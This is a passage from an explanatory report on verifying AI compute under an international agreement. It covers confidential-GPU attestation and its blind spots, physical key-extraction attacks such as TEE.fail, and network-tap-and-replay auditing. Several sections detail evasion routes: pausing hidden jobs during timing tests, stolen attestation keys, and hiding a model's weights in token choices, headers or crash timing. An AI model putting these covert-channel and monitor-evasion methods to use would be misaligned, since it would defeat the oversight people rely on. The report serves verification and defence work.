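The tests were much smaller than frontier training runs. GPT-2 has 124 million parameters, and every test ran on one GPU. In principle, several machines could each attest to their share of the data and combine their hashes, but Chantasantitam and colleagues leave attested training across machines to future work. They verified their protocol with a formal proof tool, but the proof treats the CVM and its GPU as a single unit. It therefore doesn't cover a host that moves the GPU to another CVM, which Gu and colleagues assume the host can do in their threat model.

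For a declared job, a system like this provides strong evidence that the job took place and of what kind it was. It can also help estimate how much compute the job needed. Training a language model takes about six operations per parameter per token, and the attested inputs determine the number of parameters and tokens. The GPT-2 run used roughly a billion tokens, so it needed under 10¹⁸ operations. At peak speed, an H100 could have done more than 20 times as many in the 401 minutes the run took. The attestation would be valid whether the rest of that capacity went unused while the GPU waited for data or was used for something else.

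A job produces an attestation only if someone requests one. A set of valid attestations can therefore omit jobs, just as a log written by the prover can, although its entries are much harder to fake.

### One virtual machine or the whole chip?

Attesting one deployment doesn't monitor the whole chip, which Gloria Z calls "the gaping hole" in plans to verify compute with CVMs. Undeclared work could run in several places that a report on one CVM doesn't cover.

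| Where undeclared work could run | What would expose it |
|---|---|
| In the same CVM, beside the declared job | Attested software that logs every job or refuses unapproved ones |
| In another CVM, on another GPU in the same server | A separate record for that GPU |
| In another CVM, on the same GPU at another time | An unbroken record of the GPU's sessions |
| On the same GPU with confidential mode switched off | A gap in that record |
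| On an unregistered GPU | Evidence from outside, such as sales records |

The attested CVM can address only the first of these, since it can't observe its neighbours. The operator can also turn confidential mode off by changing a setting and resetting the GPU. The GPU can then do any work, and its last attestation will still look valid.

The gap may be smaller for a GPU than for a server. A GPU in confidential mode belongs to one CVM at a time, because NVIDIA doesn't support either of its main features for sharing a GPU between programs or virtual machines in that mode. If the driver ends its session with the GPU, nobody can start a new one without a full reset, which erases the GPU's memory. So if a CVM can show that its original session is still running, the GPU should not have worked for anyone else since that session began.

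A verifier could use this to test exclusivity. Each registered GPU would run under an approved image, even when idle. The image would report at short intervals that its session was still active, answering a fresh challenge from the verifier each time. In Chantasantitam and colleagues' tests, producing the CPU and GPU attestations together took 0.7 to 1.6 seconds, so one check a minute seems practical.

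This is an inference from how the parts work, and it depends on all of them. The firewall must keep the host from giving the GPU other work during a session. The CVM must verify that the attestation comes from the GPU at the other end of its session, not from another GPU the host has substituted. The approved image must account for everything it runs.

The verifier would also need a strict policy on missing reports. In the data centre with 10,000 GPUs, the verifier had to account for about 99.7% of capacity to rule out a year-long forbidden run. Even if everything else in the record is perfect, that leaves each GPU a little over four minutes a day for crashes, updates and restarts. In a data centre ten times the size, the allowance would be 26 seconds. A prover that wanted more unreported time could blame unreliable software.

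### Hidden from the operator, hidden from observers

In an ordinary server, the operator can install monitoring software that reads the GPU's activity through the driver on the host. NVIDIA tells operators of confidential GPUs not to install the driver on the host, because the confidential virtual machine (CVM) can't use a GPU that the host has claimed. The driver runs inside the CVM instead, and the host carries encrypted data it can't interpret. As a result, a trusted host could no longer log every command sent to the GPU.

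This is what a cloud customer wants, because detailed readings of a processor's activity can reveal secrets. Gloria Z cites CounterSEVeillance, an attack that used performance counters to extract secrets from AMD's CVMs. Nertney and Mandakolathur list both performance counters and side-channel attacks as threats to a confidential GPU. But a verifier would also use such readings to tell training from inference, or to check a declared number of operations.

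NVIDIA's guide names some of what confidential mode blocks but doesn't list the readings that remain available. Benchmarks show some of them.

| Reading | In full confidential mode |
|---|---|
| Profiler traces, which show which GPU programs ran and when | Blocked |
| The detailed counters that profilers use | Closed |
| CUDA's built-in timing of GPU operations | Inaccurate |
| The GPU's own clock register | Usable in tests on B200s |
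| Power draw, overall utilisation and memory use | Readable in tests on B200s |

The last two rows come from Asad and Grunseid, who used the clock register for timing because NVIDIA restricts the normal timers to prevent leaks. They also published power and utilisation figures for confidential runs. NVIDIA's documents don't make clear whether readings of intermediate detail, such as the share of time the tensor cores are active, remain available in confidential mode. That reading probably uses the same counters as the profilers.

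A special developer mode called devtools gives profilers access to the counters, according to a reply in *Is "CC mode = on" available?*, another thread on NVIDIA's forum. However, NVIDIA's release notes warn that a GPU in devtools mode will fail attestation, so a verifier currently can't have both a valid attestation and the detailed counters at the same time.

The coarse readings may still be useful. At least power draw and memory use remain available, out of the nine readings that Rahman and Tajdari's classifier used to detect training. They would come from the driver inside the CVM, so the attested image would have to collect and sign them. A power meter outside the GPU works in any mode.

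Either method would need new baselines, because confidential mode changes how a GPU behaves. With default software and 64 simultaneous requests, a GPU running Asad and Grunseid's 8-billion-parameter model drew 687 watts in normal mode and 543 in confidential mode, while utilisation fell from 74% to 57%. A verifier using a baseline from normal mode might conclude that the GPU was doing less than its declared work. A verifier could also make the opposite mistake and suspect a hidden job. After some earlier test runs, a confidential GPU reported 100% utilisation and drew more power while doing less work, until Asad and Grunseid rebooted the machine.

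The host can also see some information that NVIDIA didn't mean to reveal. An observer could use the unencrypted command headers and the timing of transfers to tell roughly when a GPU was busy and which memory transfers were large. But a verifier using this information would be relying on a flaw, and on an untrusted host to report the data. Gu and colleagues recommend that NVIDIA encrypt the headers and disguise the timing, which would protect customers better but leave outside observers with less information.

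A more promising compromise would be for the GPU's firmware to count tensor-core operations and include an hourly total in the signed attestation report. This total would reveal very little about a model or its users, and a verifier could compare it with the operations that the logged jobs needed. The report that Gu and colleagues describe contains no such total, so NVIDIA would have to add it, and the verifier would have to trust NVIDIA's closed-source firmware to count correctly.

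## What if the hardware's owner or maker cannot be trusted?

A signed report from an enclave or a confidential GPU is good evidence only if nobody else could have signed it. In compute verification, the prover might be able to sign one because it keeps the machine in its own building, and the manufacturer might be able to because it certified the chip's key.

### Protection against a different suspect

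Chip makers designed confidential computing for customers who rent a machine and distrust the company that runs it. Google's review of Intel TDX describes the threat as a malicious or compromised host, including its hypervisor, operating system and boot firmware, all of which are software. An employee of the cloud company could also physically tamper with the machine, but Gloria Z points out that security cameras and locked cages help to deter that. In compute verification, however, the party being checked owns the cameras and cages.

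The parties' interests are different too. A cloud customer wants its software to keep secrets from the operator. A prover that runs its own data centre is both customer and operator, so it has no such secrets to protect, and it wants the key that the chip uses to sign reports. Commercial deterrence is also weaker, because a state that hides a training run has no customers to lose. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a forum post by a developer who works with networks of enclaves, quotes the former Google engineer Dionna Glaze on how this deterrence works for cloud companies. She argues that stealing from customers makes no business sense for them, because a single whistleblower could destroy the business.

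In October 2025, academic researchers demonstrated an attack called TEE.fail, as SecurityWeek's *New Attack Targets DDR5 Memory to Steal Keys From Intel and AMD* reports. Someone with physical access and less than $1,000 of equipment could use it to extract secret keys, including attestation keys, from current Intel and AMD systems and to pass GPU attestation for workloads with no protection.

### The vendors' reply

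Intel and AMD both responded that physical attacks of this kind are out of scope. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) maintains the company's earlier position. The Hacker News (2025) reports that AMD does not plan mitigations and that software countermeasures would probably be expensive. There was no evidence at the time that anyone had used the attack outside the laboratory.

The security expert Bruce Schneier rejects this defence, arguing in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) that physical access is exactly the threat enclaves are supposed to withstand. But Intel had published the limits of its memory encryption in 2021, and Georgia Tech's summary of *TEE.fail* describes the aim of these products as protection from attackers who fully control a system's *software*. The vendors seem to be right that they didn't promise protection from physical attacks, but a verifier who can't trust the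 hardware's owner needs it.

Neither company appears to have closed the gap since. Intel's technical paper *Intel Architecture Memory Protections for Confidential Computing* (April 2026) still listed only partial secrecy against physical attacks. *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, September 2026) showed that an attacker with physical access could still forge TDX attestation reports.

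Vendors do sometimes fix problems they consider out of scope. In December 2025, AMD announced in *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* that it would add mitigations for a different physical attack as an extra layer of defence. Amir (2026) reports in *AMD is adding tamper-resistant hardware to its chips* that AMD is also building protection against physical attacks into some of its silicon, though apparently into its reconfigurable Versal chips and not its server processors. A verifier can't count on vendors doing more of this. Gloria Z thinks a company gains little commercially from resisting the most extreme adversaries.

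### Trust in the maker

AMD, Intel and NVIDIA generate and certify the keys in their chips. A dishonest maker could therefore sign false reports with a key it had certified for a chip that doesn't exist, or with a copy it had kept of a real chip's key. The forum post speculates that Intel and AMD keep the root keys of every processor they ship. A verifier that recorded each chip's certificate on delivery could reject reports from the nonexistent chip, but it couldn't tell reports signed with a copied key from reports from the real chip.

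The maker could also build a flaw into the chip, for example one that makes it report the wrong hash for a certain program. Outsiders would have great difficulty finding it. They can't check a finished chip the way they can check open-source software with a reproducible build, which anyone can compile and compare with the program in use. Even Google's reviewers had to skip one component of TDX because its source code wasn't available. Gloria Z considers this lack of auditability the biggest problem with using enclaves for AI governance. Letting an auditor into the factory would help the auditor, but everyone else would then have to trust the auditor.

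Petrie and Aarne suggest scanning randomly chosen chips, which works best against a flaw present in every chip of a production run. One scan could then be enough, if the examiners recognised the flaw among the H100's 80 billion transistors. A maker that altered only a few chips would be harder to catch. If 10 chips in 10,000 were altered, a random sample of 300 would have only a 26% chance of including any of them.

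### What the remedies leave unsolved

Open designs would let anyone look for flaws in the *root of trust*, the small circuit that holds a chip's keys and starts its chain of measurements. OpenTitan, Caliptra and Tropic Square are developing such designs, and some Chromebooks already use one. But a published design doesn't show that the factory followed it, and the rest of the processor can remain closed. An open design can be as vulnerable as a closed one to an owner with physical access.

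A verifier could require signatures from chips made in different countries, so that no single maker or government could forge a report. This helps only if the keys fail independently. Confidential GPUs already involve two companies' keys, but TEE.fail defeated GPU attestation by breaking the CPU's protection of the confidential virtual machine (CVM). Each required signature also lets another party block honest reports by withdrawing its certificates.

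Another approach is to use a *physically unclonable function* (PUF), which derives a key from tiny manufacturing differences whenever the chip needs it, so the maker doesn't have to generate or store one. Gloria Z sees this as a possible exception to the rule that users must trust whoever supplied the keys. But as with Tee and Happel's fingerprints, someone still has to record which key belongs to which chip, and could register a fake. A PUF also protects only the key, so a dishonest maker could still build a chip that uses a genuine key to sign false measurements. The forum post describes a four-year programme to build a signing chip of this kind and predicts that complete enclaves that need no trusted maker will take years.

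Guards can stop attacks that require someone to handle the machine. Intel (2025) advises anyone relying on attestation to find out how well the platform is physically protected, and it has since developed a way for owners to identify their machines. *A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)* (Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney, 2026) defines a signed statement that a particular Intel platform belongs to a named owner, and Intel has released tools for creating and checking these statements. Such a statement could assure a cloud customer that its software is running on the cloud company's machine and not an attacker's. A verifier learns much less from it, since it already knows that the suspect owns the machine.

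Bronk and colleagues allow someone other than the owner to sign the statement, so an inspectorate could do it. They warn, however, that a statement is only as trustworthy as its signer. Richardson's expired 2025 proposal, *Proof of Position for Auditor managed Endorsements*, is closer to what a treaty would need, because human auditors would inspect a device and vouch for facts it can't determine itself, such as its location. But an inspection covers only the day of the visit. To rule out physical attacks between visits, guards who answer to the verifier, or to both sides, would have to watch the servers around the clock.

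Revocation works well for software flaws. Intel's *Platform Security Guidance* describes how the company issues updates after a flaw and how attestation shows which machines have installed them. But according to the forum post, no update can fix the memory encryption that TEE.fail exploits, so the weakness will last as long as the hardware. Intel's list of affected products runs from its fourth-generation Xeon server processors to the Xeon 6, so a verifier that revoked them all would have almost no TDX machines left.

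It could instead revoke only stolen keys, but it would first have to learn of the theft, and a report signed with a stolen key looks normal. Resetting a machine's identity invalidates old ownership statements, which helps when a server changes owners. But an owner who stole the old key can steal the new one too.

### Three kinds of adversary

How much of this matters depends on who the prover is. Ansari distinguishes three kinds of adversary and sets one standard for the first two and another for the third, states.

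| Adversary | Likely methods | What the hardware needs to achieve |
|---|---|---|
| Company avoiding fees or reporting rules | Altered firmware, disguised workloads, flaws in licence checks | Make cheating cost more than compliance |
| Well-resourced non-state group in a permissive country | The same, plus physical attacks on selected chips | Make cheating cost more than compliance |
| State with specialised chip laboratories | Taking chips apart or altering their circuits, and compromising the supply chain | Leave evidence that inspectors can find |

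TEE.fail makes the first two rows harder to separate. Ansari expects companies to attack mostly through software, but the equipment for TEE.fail costs under $1,000, which any company can afford. A company's main obstacle is probably keeping the attack secret. According to the forum post, tampering with servers in a guarded data centre involves a chain of people who know about it, any of whom could talk. Employees of a secret state project may have much more to fear from talking.

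Ansari also argues that a state's physical attacks don't scale, because probing or altering thousands of chips one by one would be implausibly expensive. This is a good argument for a limit built into every chip, because the prover would have to defeat it on each chip it wanted to use. The argument is weaker for attestation, because a stolen key can sign reports about work on other machines. The verifier should therefore register each server's keys and reject duplicates, so that the prover has to steal a key from every server it wants to misuse.

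Even then, the prover may not need many servers. The data centre with 10,000 GPUs has 1,250 servers if each holds eight. The 100 hidden GPUs that could reach the draft treaty's limit of 10²⁴ operations in 116 days would fit in 13 servers, which a state could probably manage by hand.

### Tamper-proof and tamper-evident

*Tamper-proof* hardware would resist every physical attack. Against states, Ansari asks only for *tamper-evident* hardware, which lets inspectors see later that an attack happened.

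Most servers don't meet even this standard. Their cases have no seals that inspectors could rely on, and a stolen key leaves no trace in the reports it signs. Inspectors could add seals, but they would have to check them often enough and on enough machines. A yearly visit could come long after a 116-day training run had finished, whereas with visits every three months, at least one would fall during the run.

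Inspectors would have to check the seals on about 260 of the 1,250 servers, chosen at random, to have a 95% chance of including at least one of the 13 altered ones. This assumes that opening a server always leaves a mark on its seal, that the prover can't replace the seal, and that nobody altered the server before the inspectors sealed it.

### When a trusted part fails

If the prover or the maker defeats a trusted component, the verifier ends up in a weaker setting, often without knowing it.

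| Setting | What fails | What the verifier really has | What it may still believe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing-trusted | No trusted component to fail | Its own clock and outside evidence | No false assurance from the machine |
| Host-enclave | The enclave | Nothing-trusted | The enclave's log is genuine |
| Trusted-host | The boot lock, or the guard on the server | Nothing-trusted | The host logged every command |
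| Confidential-GPU | The CVM, or both the CVM and the GPU | Nothing-trusted | Approved software controlled the GPU |
| Confidential-GPU | Only the GPU | Host-enclave | The GPU ran only what the CVM sent it |

In the last row, the CVM can still act as an enclave, for example by checking the GPU's matrix products. But a verifier that trusted the GPU would probably not have asked the CVM to do this.

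An enclave that runs its code correctly can still become useless to the verifier if the host learns its secrets. The residency test depends on a secret seed and Freivalds' test on a secret vector, so a cheating prover could pass both tests if the host learned these secrets in time.

A verifier that wrongly trusts its hardware may be worse off than one that never trusted it, because it may have saved money by dropping the power meters, inspections and timing tests that the other would use. Failures are also unlikely to be random, since provers with something to hide have the most reason to break the hardware. A valid signed report is therefore weakest as evidence about those provers.

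The verifier needs to collect timing and power measurements all along, as a backup to signed records. If it learns in December that the prover stole a key in March, it can no longer rely on the nine months of records signed since then, and it can't go back to time the GPUs or measure their power.

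## Can compute use be verified when no chip is trusted by both sides?

A signed record is only as trustworthy as the chip that signed it, so a verifier could instead leave the host and the GPU untrusted and check the traffic on the data centre's cables. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (Cankaya, 2026) describes a detailed plan of this kind for a treaty between rival states. The paper is a working draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US research organisation, and nobody has built the whole system. Devices on the cables would record fingerprints of all the traffic, and computers would later repeat a random sample of the work to check whether it explains that traffic.

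Cankaya advises against trying to build a processor that both sides would trust. Nuclear arms-control researchers have tried for three decades and, by Cankaya's account, have succeeded only with extremely simple chips. An attacker at the factory can sabotage a chip by altering the chemical treatment of its silicon, which leaves the visible layout unchanged and is nearly impossible to detect even with an electron microscope. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) is more hopeful and proposes a data centre that both sides have verified, whereas Cankaya's plan is meant to work without one.

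### From the cable to the verdict

Suppose a user sends a question to a chatbot that runs in a monitored data centre.

1. The question enters a *pod*, a group of perhaps a few hundred GPUs, through a monitored cable, and the reply leaves the same way. A *network tap* on the cable copies everything that passes, including file transfers, remote logins and other users' questions.
2. The tap hashes the contents in fixed groups of packets, without separating one user's question from the next. It adds no timestamps, because their last digits could carry a hidden message.
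3. The hashes leave on an optical fibre that splits in two. The prover and the verifier each receive the same hashes, note the time and store them.
4. The prover hashes its own copy of the traffic to confirm that the tap sent out nothing else. It keeps the traffic and writes a *manifest*, which lists the job behind each run of hashes.
5. Perhaps weeks later, the verifier picks some hashes at random. It sends its choice over a one-way link to an *auditing environment*, a few isolated racks inside the prover's own facility.
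6. The prover supplies the matching traffic, the manifest entries and whatever the auditing computers need to repeat the job, such as the model's weights.
7. Computers belonging to the prover, the verifier and preferably a third party each check the traffic against the hashes, reassemble the question and reply, and run the model again. They also check the rules, for example whether the model is on an approved list.
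8. The computers compare their verdicts. A verdict leaves only if they agree, on a fibre that again splits in two so that both sides get the same message. If nothing is wrong, the message can consist of just the hashes that the verifier picked.

The hashes commit the prover to its traffic before it knows which part the verifier will pick. If it can't produce data that matches a hash, it fails the check outright. If the data matches but the model gives a different reply, the two sides have to investigate, because the prover may have lied about the job or a machine may have malfunctioned. If the computers give different results, no verdict leaves the room until the two sides have investigated.

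A hash can reveal the text it covers if that text is too short. In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, Cankaya and colleagues consider a service that sends each token in its own packet. If the tap hashed every packet separately and the rest of the packet were predictable, the verifier could hash the packet with each of the 200,000 or so possible tokens and see which hash matched. Hashing 100 packets at a time would prevent this.

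The prover also has to store a lot of traffic. For 100,000 GPUs that each produce 2,000 tokens a second, Cankaya and colleagues estimate at most 1,260 petabytes a year, which would require about €22.5 million of hard drives. They estimate that this is under 1% of the data centre's cost, and compression would reduce it.

### Glass, wires and one-sided trust

Both sides have to trust the parts that control where data can go. These parts contain no processor, so inspectors from each side can examine them. For example, the simplest fibre splitter is two strands of glass fused together, which an inspector can check under a microscope. If a proper inspection would destroy the part, inspectors can replace it at very short notice and take the original to a laboratory.

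| Part | Who has to trust it | How the other side is protected |
|---|---|---|
| Fibre splitters, one-way links, enclosures | Both | Each side inspects them |
| Hash processor in the tap | Verifier | The prover recalculates every hash |
| Device that re-sends the hashes | Prover | The verifier's equipment compares what went in with what came out |
| Each side's computer in the auditing environment | Its owner | No verdict leaves unless the computers agree |
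| GPUs that run the original job | Neither | The auditing computers repeat a sample of the work |
| GPUs that repeat the work | Neither | A small trusted computer withholds the expected answer |

A dishonest tap could send the correct hashes and still signal to the verifier through their timing or small changes in the light. The prover's re-sending device prevents both by converting the light to an electrical signal and back, and by forwarding the hashes on its own schedule.

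In the last row of the table, the verifier can use ordinary GPUs for the heavy arithmetic. The verifier's small trusted computer gives a GPU the job's inputs but not the reply that the prover recorded, so a sabotaged GPU has to do the calculation and can't just return that reply.

Traffic leaving the pods needs similar treatment, because packet headers contain arbitrary numbers that a prover could use to encode messages. Cankaya and colleagues' gateway overwrites these fields with random numbers. If one side chose the numbers alone, it could send messages through them, so each side first commits to a number of its own. Both then reveal their numbers, and the gateway combines them bit by bit. The result is unpredictable as long as at least one side chose at random.

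This equipment is easier to add to existing data centres than a guarantee processor beside every chip. Cankaya expects it could be built from off-the-shelf parts, and thinks the whole system should cost less than 10% as much as the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1%.

### When does cheating stop being worthwhile?

Random checks will miss some violations. Cankaya argues that this is acceptable because a state that stays in an agreement while breaking it needs to remain hidden. The cryptographers Aumann and Lindell call such a party a *covert adversary*. An open attacker can try again after every failure, but a covert one loses as soon as the other side catches it once. Cheating is a bad bet if

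probability of detection × cost of being caught > gain from cheating

Suppose a secret training run is worth $10 billion to a state, and exposure would cost it $50 billion in sanctions and retaliation. With these invented figures, any chance of detection above 20% is enough to deter the run. Verifiers usually aim for 95% confidence, which takes far more checks. If 0.1% of the replies leaving a data centre come from a forbidden model, about 220 random checks give a 20% chance of finding one, while a 95% chance takes about 3,000.

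A secret training run is harder to catch than forbidden inference, because its result only has to be sent out once. Cankaya and colleagues' upper estimate is that 100,000 GPUs serving users send out 40 GB a second, or about 400,000 TB in 116 days, the length of the hidden run in the earlier example. A finished model of 1 TB, sent out in place of declared replies, would be one part in 400,000 of that traffic. The verifier would need about 89,000 checks, or 770 a day, for a 20% chance of hitting it, and over 10,000 a day for a 95% chance.

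Even the higher number may be feasible. Cankaya's backup plan replaces the auditing computers with *zero-knowledge proofs*, which show that a calculation is correct without revealing its inputs. zkLLM took 803 seconds on one GPU to prove that a model with 13 billion parameters had processed 2,048 tokens. That is about 108 proofs per GPU per day, so about seven GPUs could produce 770 a day and about 100 could produce 10,000. For a model a hundred times larger, Cankaya extrapolates that each proof would take ten times as much GPU time. But these proofs use integers, so they don't reproduce a GPU's rounding, a problem nobody has yet solved.

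The deterrence argument depends on numbers the verifier can't measure. A government might believe that a secret lead in AI would be decisive, and if the gain outweighs the penalty for being caught, even certain detection won't deter it unless exposure also takes away the gain. Cankaya also acknowledges that a state could build a copy of the monitoring system, practise attacks on it in secret, and then use only those that worked reliably.

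### Repeating the calculation exactly

Rounding makes a sum depend on the order of its additions, so an honest re-run can produce a different reply from the original. Cankaya proposes that the prover record everything that determines this order: the GPU model, the exact weights, the software versions, how the model is divided among GPUs, and the batch size at each step. Of these, only the batch size changes while a model is serving users. The prover would also have to avoid GPU programs that add numbers in whatever order the threads happen to finish.

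With this information, an auditing computer can imitate the original arithmetic without using the same type of GPU. Cankaya has demonstrated this for Qwen3 4B, a model with 4 billion parameters. The emulator is a proof of concept that nobody has optimised for speed. Frontier models are hundreds of times larger and spread over many GPUs.

Much depends on whether exact replay works at that scale. If the verifier has to tolerate small differences, the prover can use them to hide data in the model's choice of words. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that the best statistical checks still leave room for about 0.1 bits per token, even when the verifier knows the random seed behind each choice. For 200,000 GPUs producing 2,000 tokens a second each, that adds up to

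200,000 × 2,000 × 0.1 = 40 million bits a second

At that rate, an attacker could smuggle out a 1 TB model in just over two days, and every reply would pass inspection. This is a worst case, in which all the GPUs are busy and the attacker controls every reply. At 1% of that rate, it would still take less than eight months. The seeds must also come from a source the prover can't control, or the prover could try different seeds until the tokens encoded its message.

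*Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration* describes a related system that accepts imperfect replay and measures how much of the output the replay leaves unexplained. The better a permitted computation predicts each token, the less hidden information the token can carry. The verifier can then set a limit on the total hidden information.

One commenter on *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute*, the version of Cankaya's paper on the forum LessWrong, doubts that a verifier needs this much detail, arguing that a near-term system only has to raise a warning. The commenter would rely mainly on classifying workloads, which is cheaper but less detailed. That might be enough to detect a large training run, but not to enforce some of Cankaya's example rules, such as lists of approved models and forbidden uses.

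### Traffic and work that the record doesn't explain

Replay works for a model's replies, but other data also leaves a pod, including engineers' remote login traffic, temperature reports and messages from scheduling software. An auditing computer can't recalculate a temperature reading from the inputs. Cankaya would like nearly all outgoing traffic to be reproducible and asks readers how feasible that is. For the rest, Cankaya and colleagues suggest limiting how much unverifiable data may leave. Auditing computers could enforce these limits because the tap has hashed that data too.

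Cankaya and colleagues set no limit on what a prover could hide in incoming traffic, such as training data disguised as users' questions.

The taps also don't prevent hidden work inside a pod. At peak speed, 300 GPUs could reach the draft treaty's limit in about 39 days without sending anything past a tap until the model was finished. Cankaya therefore adds other defences. Replay shows how much of the hardware's capacity the declared work should have used, and regular memory wipes would destroy a hidden job's progress. Cankaya would also allow optional timed challenges, similar to the residency test, to check from outside what a machine holds in memory.

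Declared training is harder to monitor than inference because it can involve a whole cluster. The verifier can treat the entire cluster as one unit, which leaves a lot of room for hidden work inside, or it can tap the much faster cables between the GPUs. However, Cankaya points out in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* that a tap on the links between racks misses the traffic within each rack. It is still unclear whether splitters work reliably on the fastest optical links, since each copy takes some of the light.

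### Error or malice?

When a check fails, the prover may have cheated, a stray particle may have flipped a bit in memory, or the auditing software may have a bug, and the failure alone doesn't show which. Detection will do little to deter a prover that can blame every mismatch on a malfunction, but the agreement won't last long if the verifier treats every mismatch as a violation.

In the example of the 1 TB model, suppose 0.1% of honest jobs fail to replay because of an innocent fault. The 89,000 checks would then produce about 89 innocent mismatches, along with a 20% chance of a malicious one. Investigators would have to examine every mismatch closely enough to identify the malicious one. If they could prove malice in only half of the malicious cases, the chance of detection would have to rise from 20% to 40% to deter the same state.

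If the auditing computers caused a mismatch, a second re-run should match the recorded reply. If the original job went wrong, the mismatch will persist, but the recorded reply may still show what happened. A rounding slip usually leaves a sensible sentence with a slightly different word, while a piece of an encrypted model looks like noise. A prover that hides its message in sensible words is harder to detect, because each one looks like a rounding slip. The verifier might then have only the overall rate of mismatches as evidence, and it would need to know the rate in honest data centres for comparison.

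Crashes are ambiguous too, because a prover can fake them. Based on the failures that Meta reported while training Llama 3, Cankaya and colleagues expect about 96 hardware failures a day among 200,000 GPUs. If a prover chose the exact token at which each reply broke off, it could send about 13 bits per failure, or roughly 1,200 bits a day. That is enough for a short message but far too little for a model. The gateway could also interrupt some replies at random, which would garble the hidden message but cut off a few users' replies.

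The verifier could abuse faults as well. Its computer in the auditing environment handles the prover's secrets, and the verifier could leak them one bit at a time by making that computer's results differ from the others'. Cankaya proposes that the two sides agree on how many faults to tolerate before they investigate. They would also need to agree on a procedure that discloses more at each stage and reliably determines whether the cause was error or malice. The paper doesn't describe that procedure. Cankaya treats it as partly a political question and asks whether inspections of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons offer a model.

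### Leaks past the tap and the need for guards

A tap is useless if data can leave some other way. An insider could send data through the radio waves, sound and heat that computers give off, or through the small signals they put on their power lines. Cankaya considers radio and power lines the most serious, and proposes jammers and filters that would keep hidden signals below about 1,000 bits a second, since eliminating them is unrealistic.

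At 1,000 bits a second, sending out a 1 TB model would take about 250 years, but a hidden job whose answer fits on a page could send it out in less than half a minute.

The auditing environment needs stricter isolation, because leaking even a few bits of the prover's data could matter there. But it may occupy only three racks, which would make it much easier to protect than a whole data centre.

All of this requires people and sensors on site. Cankaya assumes continuous monitoring of the perimeter, the cabling, and everyone who enters and what they touch. Inspectors would also examine random samples of the splitters, sensors and seals. A single unmonitored cable could bypass every tap. The plan therefore relies on trusted guards instead of trusted chips. Rivals may find guards easier to agree on because each side can send its own. But the paper doesn't explain how to install the equipment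 securely, and a state has to accept foreign monitoring inside its most valuable data centres.

### Prototypes in 2026

Researchers have tested some of the parts separately. Cankaya and colleagues simulated their gateway in software at about 39 million bits a second. Their 100,000-GPU example would need about 320 billion bits a second, roughly 8,000 times as much, but they note that other teams have built devices of this kind for links of 100 billion bits a second. Cankaya's team hasn't yet built a gateway in hardware, and expects a demonstration to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months.

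Amodo Design is working on several components. Amodo's *Network Traffic Hashing* describes a hashing device behind a tap and the options for what it hashes, from the whole packet, including headers, to just the contents. For the memory wipes, samdorey first erased over 1,900 MB of the 2 GB of memory in a Raspberry Pi, a cheap single-board computer, then moved on to the H200 server. A wipe can't erase the software that performs it, but samdorey expects to leave less than 1 GB unwiped in total. Network switches also have memory, and Amodo hasn't yet worked out how to wipe it.

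Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* also announces a pilot that combines taps with re-execution on a rack of H200s. The pilot would compare results using a statistical method called DiFR, so it would not test exact replay. Amodo gives no results yet.

Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026), in *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, tested a simpler check that measures only how much data passes between servers. They ran training and inference on two servers with two A100s each. Training sent about 1 GB a second between the servers, 100,000 times as much as inference, which sent about 10 KB. Image generation peaked at 700 KB a second, still under their proposed limit of 1 MB.

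They also tried to evade the limit with DiLoCo, a training method in which the servers synchronise only occasionally. This cut the total traffic from over 10 TB to about 100 GB, which would still take 28 hours to send at 1 MB a second. They conclude that the limit withstands basic attempts at evasion. Their measurements came from software on the servers, so a real verifier would have to measure the traffic or enforce the limit from outside the servers.

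None of these tests involved a determined attacker. Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* describes an 18-month project to run tests that do, using 16 H100s at a government-funded research institute. The institute will plan the attacks without telling Lucid what they are, and the results will be public even if the defences fail. Lucid's first setup relies partly on enclaves and records statistics about network traffic instead of its contents, so it will test a different design from Cankaya's. In a status report that Lucid summarises, Amodo rates the security of re-execution servers, the installation of taps and physical security as "not on track", and reports that nobody has started attack tests on re-execution.

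## What can an enforcer conclude in each setting?

Suppose a company declares that the 1,000 GPUs in its data centre serve one approved model. A former employee tells the enforcer that some of them also train another model, which the rules forbid. The tip isn't proof, so the enforcer looks for evidence from the machines.

The draft treaty's limit of 10²⁴ operations is about 3.2% of what these GPUs can do in a year at 10¹⁵ operations a second each. To rule out a forbidden run lasting a year, the enforcer therefore has to account for roughly 97% of the data centre's capacity.

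The enforcer can record a result, question the company, inspect the site or impose a penalty, and each of these steps needs better evidence than the one before. Recording a result does not harm an innocent company, but an inspection interrupts its work and may expose its secrets, and a fine or a lost licence is hard to undo.

### With nothing trusted

The enforcer receives answers to its puzzles and times them with its own clock. Suppose that over a week, 988 GPUs solve the matrix puzzle in the expected time and 12 take about 70% longer. Monfared and colleagues measured a delay of about that size when a 7-billion-parameter model was running on the same H100.

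The enforcer knows only that something slowed the answers from 12 registered GPUs. The company may have sent more users to those servers, or the servers may be in a hot corner of the building. The enforcer also can't rule out hidden jobs on the other 988 GPUs, because a host can pause a hidden job while it solves a puzzle.

The enforcer should record the delay and, if it recurs on the same GPUs, ask the company to explain it. It could also ask the company to move users off those 12 GPUs and then test them again. If they stay slow, the hardware is the most likely cause, because a company that was cheating competently would have paused its hidden job before the second test. If they speed up, their workload was the cause, but the enforcer still can't tell whether it consisted only of users' questions.

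A failed residency test is somewhat stronger evidence if the rules require the company to keep a 60 GB challenge block in each GPU's memory. Repeated late answers then suggest that the company broke this rule, regardless of what it used the memory for. But the block leaves little memory for the approved model, and an honest service might need more than that at busy hours. Repeated failures without a good explanation would justify an inspection.

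A timing result alone wouldn't justify a penalty, because nobody has measured how often honest GPUs fail these tests. Monfared and colleagues say a future protocol might use their measurements to detect covert GPU sharing, but they haven't designed one.

### With an enclave on the host

An enclave gives the enforcer a signed log and can check a random sample of the model's calculations. If the samples match, the approved model probably did the declared work, and the enforcer can estimate how many operations the whole service needed.

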